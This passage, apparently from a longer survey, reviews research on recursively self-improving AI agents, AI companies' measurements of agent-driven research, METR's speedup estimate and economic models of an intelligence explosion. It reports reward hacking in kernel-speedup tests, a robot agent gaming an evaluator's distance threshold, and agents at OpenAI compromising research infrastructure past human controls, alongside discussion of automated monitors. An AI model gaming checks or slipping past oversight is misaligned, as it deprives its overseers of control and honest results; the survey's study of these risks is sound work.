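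The Darwin Gödel Machine, from 2025, applies the idea to a complete coding agent and keeps an archive of every working version. One round goes as follows:

1. The program picks an agent from the archive, favouring high scores and agents with few descendants.
2. The agent goes through records of tasks it failed and changes its own code.
3. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks.
4. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive.

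An agent can rewrite its tools, its prompts and the order of its steps, but not the language model, the tests or the rule for picking from the archive. Over 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, which uses real software bugs, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The gains were smaller in a run where the part that makes the changes was frozen.

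These gains were measured on the same tasks used to decide which agents did well, so they can overstate the general improvement. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, give an example from a successor, the Mendel Gödel Machine. Its agents improved by 42 percentage points, from 50.8% to 93.2%, on the 60 Polyglot tasks used during evolution. On two sets of new tasks, the final agent still improved, but by 10.0 and 13.3 points, less than a third as much.

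Two other successors changed the search. The Huxley-Gödel Machine picks agents by how well their descendants do, because an agent that programs well may not produce better agents. In the Mendel experiments, however, the agent this method evolved scored 3.4 points lower than the original on one of the new sets. Hyperagents can also edit the routine that proposes changes. In the test of whether an improved routine carried over to new kinds of task, the improved task-solving code moved with it. As Chen and colleagues note, that comparison cannot separate the effect of a better routine from that of a better starting point.

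### AIDE², an agent that rewrites a research agent

The Darwin Gödel Machine selects agents for ordinary programming skill, on the assumption that better programmers will be better at improving themselves. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI that selects directly for research skill. It has two loops.

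In the inner loop, a research agent receives some code and a score to raise. It writes one version after another until it has spent a fixed sum of money, then submits the version it judges best. The tasks cover training machine-learning models, writing heuristics for hard optimization problems, and improving the harnesses of other agents. The agent can check a public score as it works. A private score on other data then determines its grade:

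grade of an agent = average private score of its submissions over all tasks

In the outer loop, a second research agent reads the code and grades of the earlier agents, then rewrites the best one's code. If the rewrite gets a higher grade, it becomes the next version to rewrite. Because the budget is fixed, a new agent can't raise its grade by using more resources. The private score also matters, because about a quarter of the rejected rewrites had beaten the current best agent on the public score.

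In eight days without human intervention, AIDE² proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749 on the same tasks. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites.

The human-built agent also did all the rewriting in the outer loop, so in the main run a fixed improver made repeated gains. The outer agent used Claude Opus 4.7 and the inner agent used the less expensive Gemini 3 Flash, and neither language model changed.

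Srikanth and colleagues then tested the agents on four benchmarks that had not been used for selection. ALE-Bench consists of optimization problems from programming contests, and FML-Bench consists of realistic machine learning research projects. For WeatherBench 2, the agents had to improve the core of a physics-based weather model, a kind of problem that the selection tasks did not include. Higher scores are better, and the margins are standard errors.

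| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-bench Lite | WeatherBench 2 | FML-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 15.0 ± 0.9 |
| Best agent at step 47 | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 19.7 ± 1.2 |
| Final agent (step 85) | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 19.9 ± 1.1 |
| Human-built agent | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 0.404 ± 0.193 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |

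The final agent beat the starting agent on all four, so the gains were not limited to the selection tasks. Its lead over the human-built agent is clear only on ALE-Bench, where the human-built agent did no better than the starting one. The two nearly tied on MLE-bench Lite and FML-Bench. The weather result comes from three runs of a single task, and the human-built agent's results there varied widely.

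The size of the gain also depended on the language model. On ALE-Bench, with a larger budget, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 in the final harness, while the much stronger Claude Fable 5 scored 1796 in the original one. On MLE-bench Lite, Fable 5 did about equally well in either harness. A better harness can make up for a weaker model on some tasks, but a strong model may not benefit from it on others.

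Reward hacking, meaning getting a better score without the intended benefit, became less common even though the loop did not select against it. The researchers asked the agents to speed up kernels, then put each kernel into a real training run. They counted a case as reward hacking if the kernel crashed or kept less than half of its apparent speedup. The starting agent did this in 55% of 38 cases, the final agent in 32% and the human-built one in 39%. The fall from the starting agent to the final agent is substantial, but the final and human-built agents differ by only about three cases.

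### The ignition test

Srikanth and colleagues ran what they call an ignition test to find out whether an improved agent was also better at improving agents. They put the best agent from step 47 in charge of the outer loop for 50 steps. Over three runs each from the same starting agent, the improved agent averaged 0.780 and the human-built one 0.782, the near-tie mentioned earlier.

The improved agent got close to its final level after about 20 steps and the human-built one after about 40, so the improved agent may have been faster. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive because each agent had three runs and the runs differed widely. More runs, each followed by the full set of outside benchmarks, would have cost too much.

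The tie may also have occurred because a harness can add little more to Gemini 3 Flash on these tasks. The original run, which the human-built agent led throughout, ended near the same score, at 0.778. If so, a good improver and a mediocre one would reach the same score and differ only in speed. Harder tasks, or a new starting agent far below the limit, would make the test more informative.

### Where the agent's ideas came from

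The final agent's main change was a new search policy. The starting agent always built on its highest-scoring program, so nearly everything it wrote descended from one early draft. The final agent divides its programs among five strategies, such as "conservative" and "aggressive rewrite", and usually chooses between them with a rule called UCB1. Peter Auer and colleagues published UCB1 in 2002 for bandit problems, named after slot machines, in which a player must decide how often to try each machine. In its standard form, the rule picks the option with the highest value of

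average reward + √(2 ln n / k)

where n is the number of trials so far and k is the number of times the player has tried that option. Suppose that after 100 trials one strategy has averaged 0.75 over 50 attempts and another has averaged 0.60 over five. Their values are 0.75 + 0.43 = 1.18 and 0.60 + 1.36 = 1.96, so the rule picks the second, about which less is known. Every five steps, the agent also continues its best program under a different strategy, in case the current one has stopped working.

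Most of the rejected ideas were also familiar. Srikanth and colleagues list ten representative rejected proposals and match nine to published methods, including separate populations, tournaments, restarts and majority votes. They describe the matches as related ideas rather than exact copies.

This is roughly what Jilk would predict if language gives a machine access to human knowledge. The evolutionary search had to use its trials to rediscover an update rule resembling Lion, whereas AIDE² could draw on UCB1 because its language model had been trained on text and code in which the method appears many times. This knowledge supplied candidates worth testing, but the tests were still necessary, since 92 of the 99 rewrites failed or were not good enough.

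However, nobody knows whether the bandit rule raised the grade, which weakens the case. Srikanth and colleagues say it is unclear which parts of the final agent matter. When they replayed one accepted rule, meant to avoid choosing a program that had scored well by luck, it changed no choices. Other changes may explain more of the gain. The final agent sends its language model a short summary instead of the full history, which made prompts about 50 times shorter by the end of runs on two of the benchmarks and left more money for further attempts. It also repaired a scoring script that had failed every case in a task whenever one case crashed. That repair could have raised the grade on the selection tasks without making the agent a better researcher, although it would not explain the gains on the outside benchmarks.

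Removing the bandit rule from the final agent would show whether the rule helps. Replacing the outer language model with random edits to the same code would measure how much the model's knowledge contributes. AIDE² would presumably do much worse with random edits, because most of them would break a program of that size.

If AIDE² is a case of access to human knowledge, it supports Jilk's view that such knowledge is valuable but counts against his premise that a machine needs grounded concepts to use it. Knowing how programmers use UCB1 was enough for the model to apply it to a search program, without experience of slot machines or anything else physical.

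### Agents that change their own weights

A harness can only direct what a language model already does. Changing the model's weights could in principle go further, and several systems from 2026 attempt it. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) trained a model with 35 billion weights to write and revise machine-learning programs, using 5,758 automatically scored tasks and rewarding changes that worked. With the same search program, the model earned medals in 60.6% of attempts on MLE-bench Lite, up from 39.4% before training. On a separate set of scientific tasks, it matched the best published result 70% of the time, up from 50%.

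This improves the part that proposes improvements, which the main run of AIDE² did not do. But people designed the training, and the trained model did not train its successor.

MASS, by researchers at Sakana AI and the University of California, Berkeley, does close that loop. Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, used one model, Qwen3.6-27B, as the worker, the judge and the planner. The tasks were research projects in finance, robotics and pharmacy, which have no automatic score. One cycle works as follows:

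1. The planner writes a workflow in plain English. It divides the project among several copies of the model and specifies what each copy must report and in what order they work.
2. The copies carry out the project.
3. The judge compares the result with the best so far and explains its verdict. The planner uses the explanation to revise the workflow.
4. After several revisions, the copies repeat each project 18 times with the best workflow, and the judge ranks the results.
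5. The researchers' program trains the model on records of the highest-ranked attempts, with the workflow removed from the prompt.

The new model then takes over all three roles. Lee and colleagues ran two cycles and used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 as outside judges. On three projects excluded from training, the first new model beat the original in 53.9% of judgements and the second beat it in 69.9%. The model also became a better judge, although nobody trained it for that. Its agreement with the outside judges rose from 73% to 91% and then 93%.

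They also checked whether the planner had improved. The original model carried out workflows from both planners, so the workers were the same in each comparison. The new planner's workflows won 64% of the comparisons. This is good evidence that one cycle produced a better improver, although the new planner also had a better judge and better workers while it was searching for its workflows.

Other results suggest that the model learned a useful habit more than a new ability. The original model delegated work to copies of itself unprompted in one of 110 runs, and the final model did so in 87. When Lee and colleagues told both the original and the first new model to organise a team, the new one won 53.5% of the time, down from 62.4% without that instruction. Much of its lead had come from organising a team without being told to, which the original could already do when asked.

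Results on the public benchmarks were mixed. On MLR-Bench, where the task is to write a complete research paper, the score rose from 1.58 to 2.40 out of 10 because the model delivered 50 papers in 60 attempts instead of 31, and a missing paper counts as zero. Finishing more often is a real gain in research work, but there is no sign that the papers themselves got better. The average score of delivered papers fell slightly, from 3.07 to 2.88. On two coding benchmarks, the pass rate dropped by one or two percentage points.

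Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MetaRSI / RSI2*, combined changes to data, harness and weights in one system with three levels. The lowest level generates training data, edits the harness or trains the model. The middle level chooses which of these to do next and rewrites the instructions for doing it. The top level revises how the middle level chooses. The same language model fills every role. Like the stack of learning-rate tuners, the hierarchy has a fixed top level.

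Tan and colleagues tested the improver by making two copies of one system and giving each the same budget. The original improver raised one copy's score by 4.9 points, and the updated improver raised the other's by 7.2. This is the clearest measured gain in the ability to improve among these systems. The test covered only one update of the improver, so it doesn't show whether the next update would add as much.

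In all of these systems, gradient descent makes the final change to the weights, and the language model only chooses the data or settings. *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026) describes SELFWRITE, a design that removes this step. The model reasons about its own weights and writes a program that edits them directly. Each accepted edit changes the model that writes the next one. Kirsch and Schmidhuber's network also made every change to its own weights, but it did so without using language.

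### An audit of the evidence

Chen and colleagues examined how well such claims hold up. They searched for papers with "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant in the title or abstract, up to 17 October 2026, and found 173. More than 100 had appeared since the start of September. In 114 of the 173, researchers had built and tested a system that improved something, and in 90 of those they described their own system as recursive self-improvement.

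Of these 90 studies, 60% tested the final system on tasks that were not used to choose it. Only 22% ran the whole process at least twice and tested the outcome each time, so for most of the others a lucky run could explain the result. Twenty-six studies claimed to have produced a better improver, and 23 of those made some related comparison. Only four of the 26 ran an earlier and a later improver from the same starting point on the same budget.

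Chen and colleagues show why the starting point matters with an example in which two systems, A and B, both score zero. Any improver will raise A by 0.1 and B by 0.8, because B is easier to improve. If a process reaches A early and B later, its gains jump from 0.1 to 0.8 and the improver seems to have become far better, although it has not changed. Conversely, an improver may get better while its gains shrink, because the system it works on is approaching the best possible score.

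Of the four proper comparisons, three come from STOP, MetaRSI and MASS, and the fourth tested whether an agent had become better at updating its own skills. The later improver did better in all but STOP, where the results were mixed. Two further studies tested several successive improvers from the same starting point and both found gains, but they did not state that the budgets were equal. Showing that improvement compounds would require a series of such tests in which the improver's advantage kept growing.

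The audit also describes cases in which a process approved its own changes without making real progress. In one robotics study, every accepted change had passed several tests, yet the robot never completed the target task in 123 rounds. The evaluator counted a reach as successful at a certain distance from the object, and the agent learned to stop at that distance. People also had to repair the harness about twice for every skill the process accepted. In a study of heart recordings, gains on outside tests shrank from 13.07 points in the first round to 3.01 and then 0.38. In RSIBench-Data, where agents choose training data, 78% of the searches that continued past their best result ended on a worse one.

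The robot's failure resembles what Jilk feared from a machine that doesn't understand the purpose of its task. But an ordinary optimizer would have exploited the same loophole, and a person whose pay depended on the test results might have too. A better evaluator would have helped regardless of what the agent understood.

The audit searched for a phrase, so it misses systems whose developers describe them differently. A language model did most of the first reading, and it agreed with the final, human-checked answers in only 81% of the entries in a random sample. In that sample, 45% of the studies used fresh tasks and 14% tested repeated runs, both lower than in the full count. The figure of four out of 26 is more secure because an independent reader checked every claim of a better improver. The other 22 systems may still have improved, since researchers seldom ran the right test.

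No one ran that test on the optimizers that trained one another in 2021 either. Systems with and without language have both shown signs that an improved version can make better improvements, but only for a few rounds. The four comparisons in the audit each tested a language-model system against an earlier version of itself. None included an improver without language, so they cannot show how much of the gain depends on language.

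## Language-model agents at work in AI companies

Most experiments on self-improving agents had small budgets and did not change the underlying language model. AI companies use agents to work on the models they sell, with far more computing power. Google DeepMind's figures for AlphaEvolve, such as the 1% cut in Gemini's training time, measure the savings from particular pieces of code. Anthropic and OpenAI have tried to measure more broadly how much of their research agents do and how often the agents succeed.

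### Anthropic's records of its own work

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls the eightfold rise "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

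Some of the new code also does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were useful, but the company had managed without them, so they don't mean its next model arrived four years sooner.

Anthropic also gives every new model the same test. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and must make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

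The starting code left a lot of room for improvement, so real training runs will speed up by far less than 52 times. But the comparisons between models, and between models and people, are fair because the task stayed the same. An optimizer without language could also be tested on a version of this task, but Anthropic reports no such comparison. MetaSchedule, which matched language models on chip kernels of the usual sizes, already does a narrower job of the same kind.

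In another experiment, people chose the problem and the scoring, and agents did the rest of the research. The problem was whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant doing no better than the weak supervisor alone, and 100% meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached about 23% in a week. A group of Claude agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined work, with about $18,000 of computing.

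The agents worked roughly ten times as many hours as the two researchers, though they cost little for that much research. A more serious limitation is that the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. The agents solved the problem they were scored on, but the company could not simply use their solution in its next model.

Anthropic then tested research judgement. It found 129 moments when one of its researchers, working with Claude, took a wrong turn. It gave various models the work up to that moment and had them suggest a next step. Another Claude model, which was also given the outcome of the session, compared each suggestion with what the researcher did. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons and Mythos Preview won 64%.

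These were all moments when a person had chosen badly, which favoured the models. In 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice had been good, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. A model that often catches mistakes but seldom improves on good decisions would be a valuable assistant, but it could not yet replace the person who runs the project.

### How Anthropic decided that Claude "led" the work

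In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI companies publish how much of their research AI performs, how well they oversee their agents, and how they divide their computing power. On the first measure, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic rated AI involvement in its internal AI research and development. Anthropic used a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy, much like the levels for self-driving cars. At the "led" level, just below full autonomy, the AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise.

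Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into 542 broader and narrower categories. Claude investigated how people and agents carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how far AI had automated it. The second model rated more than 90% of the work as at least collaborative between people and AI, and none as fully autonomous.

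One Claude model rated the work of others from written records, which probably leave out some of what people contributed, such as a decision made in a conversation. Claude's role may also have grown more gradually than the jump from 1% to 26% suggests. If Claude already did most of a task in February but a person stepped in twice, the task would count as collaboration. Once the person only had to check the result, it would count as led by Claude, although Claude's share of the work had grown only a little.

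Human raters could check a sample of these judgements. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

### OpenAI's count of finished tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August, the company's researchers were running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing on agents each day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Researchers also asked colleagues for technical help less often, and one team stopped holding its help sessions.

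eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly objects that 3.1 times as much labour need not produce 3.1 times as much research. An agent that spends all night on a bad idea adds to the total. In August, researchers ran more experiments per person than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but the company's supply of computing had also grown a lot.

Success rates are more informative. OpenAI had an AI agent judge whether other agents had done what researchers asked, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed. A second report in November, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), brought the measurements up to date. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

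| Work the agents completed without human help | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that would take a person two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Tasks that would take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Language can't explain the difference, since the agents read and write text in both.

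The success rate has risen a lot since March, but researchers choose which tasks to give the agents, and their choices change. The rate would rise even without better agents if researchers learned which tasks agents are good at. If researchers instead began assigning more ambitious tasks, as OpenAI's data on the mix of tasks suggest, the increase would understate how much the agents had improved. Giving successive models the same set of real research tasks would separate improvement in the agents from changes in the tasks. OpenAI's September figures also leave out tasks whose outcome the judging agent could not determine.

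Planning made up a minimal part of the agents' output in August, and OpenAI says people still set priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue. In November the company still described humans as "central to AI development" (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*), although its heaviest users had agent bills of $23,000 a day by then.

### METR's estimate of the speedup

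Agents could do a quarter of a company's research without its models improving any faster. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, studied the pace of improvement in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

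METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
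| The same index under other reasonable methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

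The result also depends on models the public can't use. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that a single jump at Mythos Preview, with an otherwise unchanged pace, could explain the data from released models alone. Adding unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made that explanation much less convincing.

METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading of that figure, Anthropic would have progressed at 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet, on its own, make very significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers described early signs of such contributions.

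Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic withheld it because the details could help other developers move faster. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and an analysis of bottlenecks. It also includes METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

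Anthropic did not pay METR for the work, though it supplied free use of its models. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR itself mentions a more lasting pressure, since it could lose future access to companies if it criticises redactions.

Still, METR went further than Anthropic had in public. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version of Anthropic's August risk report said AI was speeding up the company's research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

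The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress that AI plausibly caused. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. An AI company may gain from sounding advanced, but Anthropic also had a reason to report a figure below 2.

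### Whether more code means faster progress

Sceptics had good reasons to doubt the earlier figures. In October 2025, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that if AI wrote 90% of a company's code, engineers would become less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to generate a lot of code of very little value. Tom's Hardware wondered whether Anthropic's June report was marketing in *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message*.

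The most disputed figure comes from a March 2026 poll in which Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff to compare their output with Mythos Preview to what it would have been without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, and cited METR's finding that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) had found that an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing.

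Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* compared the poll with the pace of AI progress. It guessed that progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast, so a true fourfold gain should have brought Anthropic close to a doubling, which the company denied. Anthropic had estimated that a doubling would take about a 40-fold gain, roughly ten times what it observed, but Redwood Research thought this estimate was far too high. Redwood Research concluded that either the poll or Anthropic's denial had to be wrong, and it doubted the poll.

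Kwa, a METR researcher, argued from the amount of code written that the gain was plausibly more than twofold. Suppose that writing code used to take half of a researcher's time, and that each piece of code requires a fixed amount of other work. If AI made the coding instantaneous, the other work would fill the whole day, so the researcher could finish at most twice as many projects and write twice as much code. But code at Anthropic rose eightfold, so either AI also sped up the other work or each project now uses more code.

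Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions. One commenter on the post said they tested more product ideas in code than before but found good ones about as often. The main weakness of the argument is that eight times as much code could likewise include many tests of poor ideas.

METR's November assessment is better evidence than either the poll or the code, because it starts from what the models can do. It also turns Redwood Research's argument around: if progress did double, and AI was the main cause, then AI must have sped up the researchers several times over. Cotra estimates by how much:

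1. Progress comes from larger training runs as well as better algorithms. If training runs grow no faster than before, algorithms must improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Better algorithms require both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speedup of algorithms is the square root of the speedup of labour, so labour must speed up by a factor of four to nine.
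3. Improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times from the company's internal models, which is fairly close to Cotra's figure. Cotra calls her figure very uncertain, and it would be lower if AI contributed less than METR thinks.

The assessment is also more persuasive because it surprised sceptics. Mowshowitz notes that METR's own team had not expected much acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Counting code exaggerates how much agents contribute, but Anthropic's models do seem to be improving faster, probably in large part because of AI.

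### What the records can't separate

This evidence does not show whether the help had to come from systems that use language. No company has reported running a comparison group of researchers who work without language models. Such a group would show how much the agents add, but it would not show what AI research is like without language, because its members would still have the faculty Jilk described. They would read papers, argue about results and write instructions.

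A test of Jilk's claim would also have to exclude people. A company could give its agents and a non-linguistic optimizer the same starting code, the same scoring and the same amount of computing, including the computing used to train the language model. Anthropic's speed test would be a good place to start because it has a fixed goal and needs no human judgement along the way.

The records include examples of the work agents have taken over. In one case, a routine software upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic. An engineer gave Claude a little text about the problem and access to the computers. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging flag responsible, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, compared with an estimated two to three days for a person.

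Claude could draw up its own list of settings to try because it had learned from text what such systems contain, whereas an ordinary optimizer would have needed somebody to list them first. This fits the weak reading of Jilk's claim. It also suggests that work on software does not need the perceptual half of the faculty he describes, where current models still perform poorly.

But Jilk's first condition requires a system to build its successor without human help, and no company says its agents can do that. People still choose the goals. Anthropic argues that this may matter less than it seems, because ideas as important as the Transformer come years apart and most progress between them consists of scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, which agents already do well.

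The argument is sound but incomplete, because the work that people still do limits the total speedup. If that work made up a tenth of the original total and agents did the rest instantly, research would go only ten times as fast. Anthropic has already met a limit of this kind, since its agents write code faster than people can review it. It now has Claude review every proposed change too. In a retrospective test, this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of Anthropic's chatbot website.

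### Optimizers without language inside the companies

Methods that use no language are still part of this work. Gradient descent sets the weights of the models that the agents help to build, and Google says it uses AlphaChip to lay out the chips that train Gemini. It is harder to tell how much the companies still rely on methods such as TPE and CMA-ES to choose hyperparameters. Anthropic's June report and OpenAI's September report count code, experiments and agent activity, and neither mentions such methods.

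This leaves a gap in the evidence, because a count of agents' work can include work done by an ordinary optimizer. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to find a good learning rate, and the agent writes a short script that starts a TPE search. The records would show that an agent completed the task, although TPE chose every value tried. Conversely, agents may now be guessing settings that an optimizer used to find. Companies could close this gap by recording whether a person, a language model or a numerical search proposed each change they adopted in training.

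### Whether people can still stop the work

Jilk's second condition is that a system must be able to keep people from interrupting it. In a case that bears on this, OpenAI discovered on 20 July 2026 that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company shut down the service that ran its training environments, then restored it with much tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release.

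The agents had got past people's controls, but people could still stop them. Stopping one model did not stop the research, however. In August, OpenAI restricted its Astra model after early signs that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, computing for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59.2%, and other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. Most of the work could continue without the agents resisting the restriction, because researchers had other uses for the chips.

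Much of the supervision is also automatic. In August, one of Anthropic's monitoring systems checked more than a billion decisions by agents before they took effect, and blocked about one in 47,000. Another flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for further examination, and people review only the 50 or so with the highest priority. People at both companies can still shut the agents down, but they increasingly rely on other AI systems to detect when they should.

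## How the returns compare

AI agents can speed up a company's research without starting an intelligence explosion. If each improvement takes more work to find than the last, better AI may only keep progress going at its old pace. The outcome depends on the returns, meaning how much improvement each unit of research effort yields and how that changes as improvements accumulate. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) identifies these returns as the key issue in Good's argument.

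### When improvement feeds on itself

Economists usually start from a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995. Let S be the level of software, measured by how little computing it needs to reach a given ability, and let R be research effort. Then

dS/dt = S¹⁻ᵇ × Rᵃ

The exponent a measures how well effort converts into progress. It is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work. The exponent b measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If b is above zero and research effort stays constant, percentage growth slows.

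Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in step with S, and the equation becomes

dS/dt = S¹⁺ᵃ⁻ᵇ

Growth accelerates if a is larger than b (a/b > 1). Each doubling of S takes 2ᵇ⁻ᵃ times as long as the one before. The table shows two cases in which a is 1 and the first doubling takes a year.

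| Doubling | b = 0.5, so a/b = 2 | b = 1.5, so a/b = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 months | 17 months |
| Third | 6 months | 24 months |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 34 months |
| Fifth | 3 months | 48 months |
| Total for a 32-fold gain | 34 months | 135 months |

With a ratio of 2, the equation reaches infinity after 41 months, though growth would hit some limit before then. Progress slows with a ratio of 0.67, even though AI does all the research. In this model, an intelligence explosion follows only if the ratio is high enough, whereas Good thought one would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines.

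Language could affect every part of the equation, though it isn't a term in it. Stored knowledge can make each unit of effort achieve more, as when the names of the settings helped the chip-designing agent. Language can also make ideas run out more slowly by letting a search add options its designers left out. An optimizer without language has the same feedback, since faster software lets it run more trials per chip. But in a fixed search space it eventually runs out of good candidates, and b becomes very large.

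### Estimates of the ratio

When people do the research and both quantities grow steadily, the ratio is easy to express:

a/b = growth rate of software efficiency / growth rate of research effort

The top of this fraction is the background rate of algorithmic progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates it at about sixfold a year, so a given ability takes about a sixth of the computing it took a year earlier. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he says most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

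Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, list other estimates of the rate, from 1.5 times a year for pre-training small models to 10 times a year for the whole of development. They assume that research effort triples each year, based on the growth in staff and chips. The lowest rate then gives a ratio of 0.4, the sixfold rate 1.6 and the highest 2.1. They use a threefold rate, which gives exactly 1.

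Two earlier studies are just as inconclusive. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho of Epoch AI, covers several fields. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, summarise its finding as possible values above 1, based on imperfect and mixed evidence. The other study was done by Eth and Davidson (2025) at Forethought, a research organisation. According to Cunningham and colleagues, both studies' estimates imply that growth would not accelerate if research effort stayed constant. An explosion would therefore need AI to add to that effort.

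AI does not yet do all the research, so Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how much better models add to it. They multiply three quantities, and progress accelerates by itself if the product exceeds 1:

return to research × extra research effort per point of capability × points of capability per unit of efficiency

The return to research is the ratio a/b, which they put at 1. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index and put the last quantity at 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. Each extra point must then raise research effort by at least 15%. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in output from Claude while the index rose by 16 points, or about 9% per point. This is well below the 15% threshold, and the fourfold figure is probably too high.

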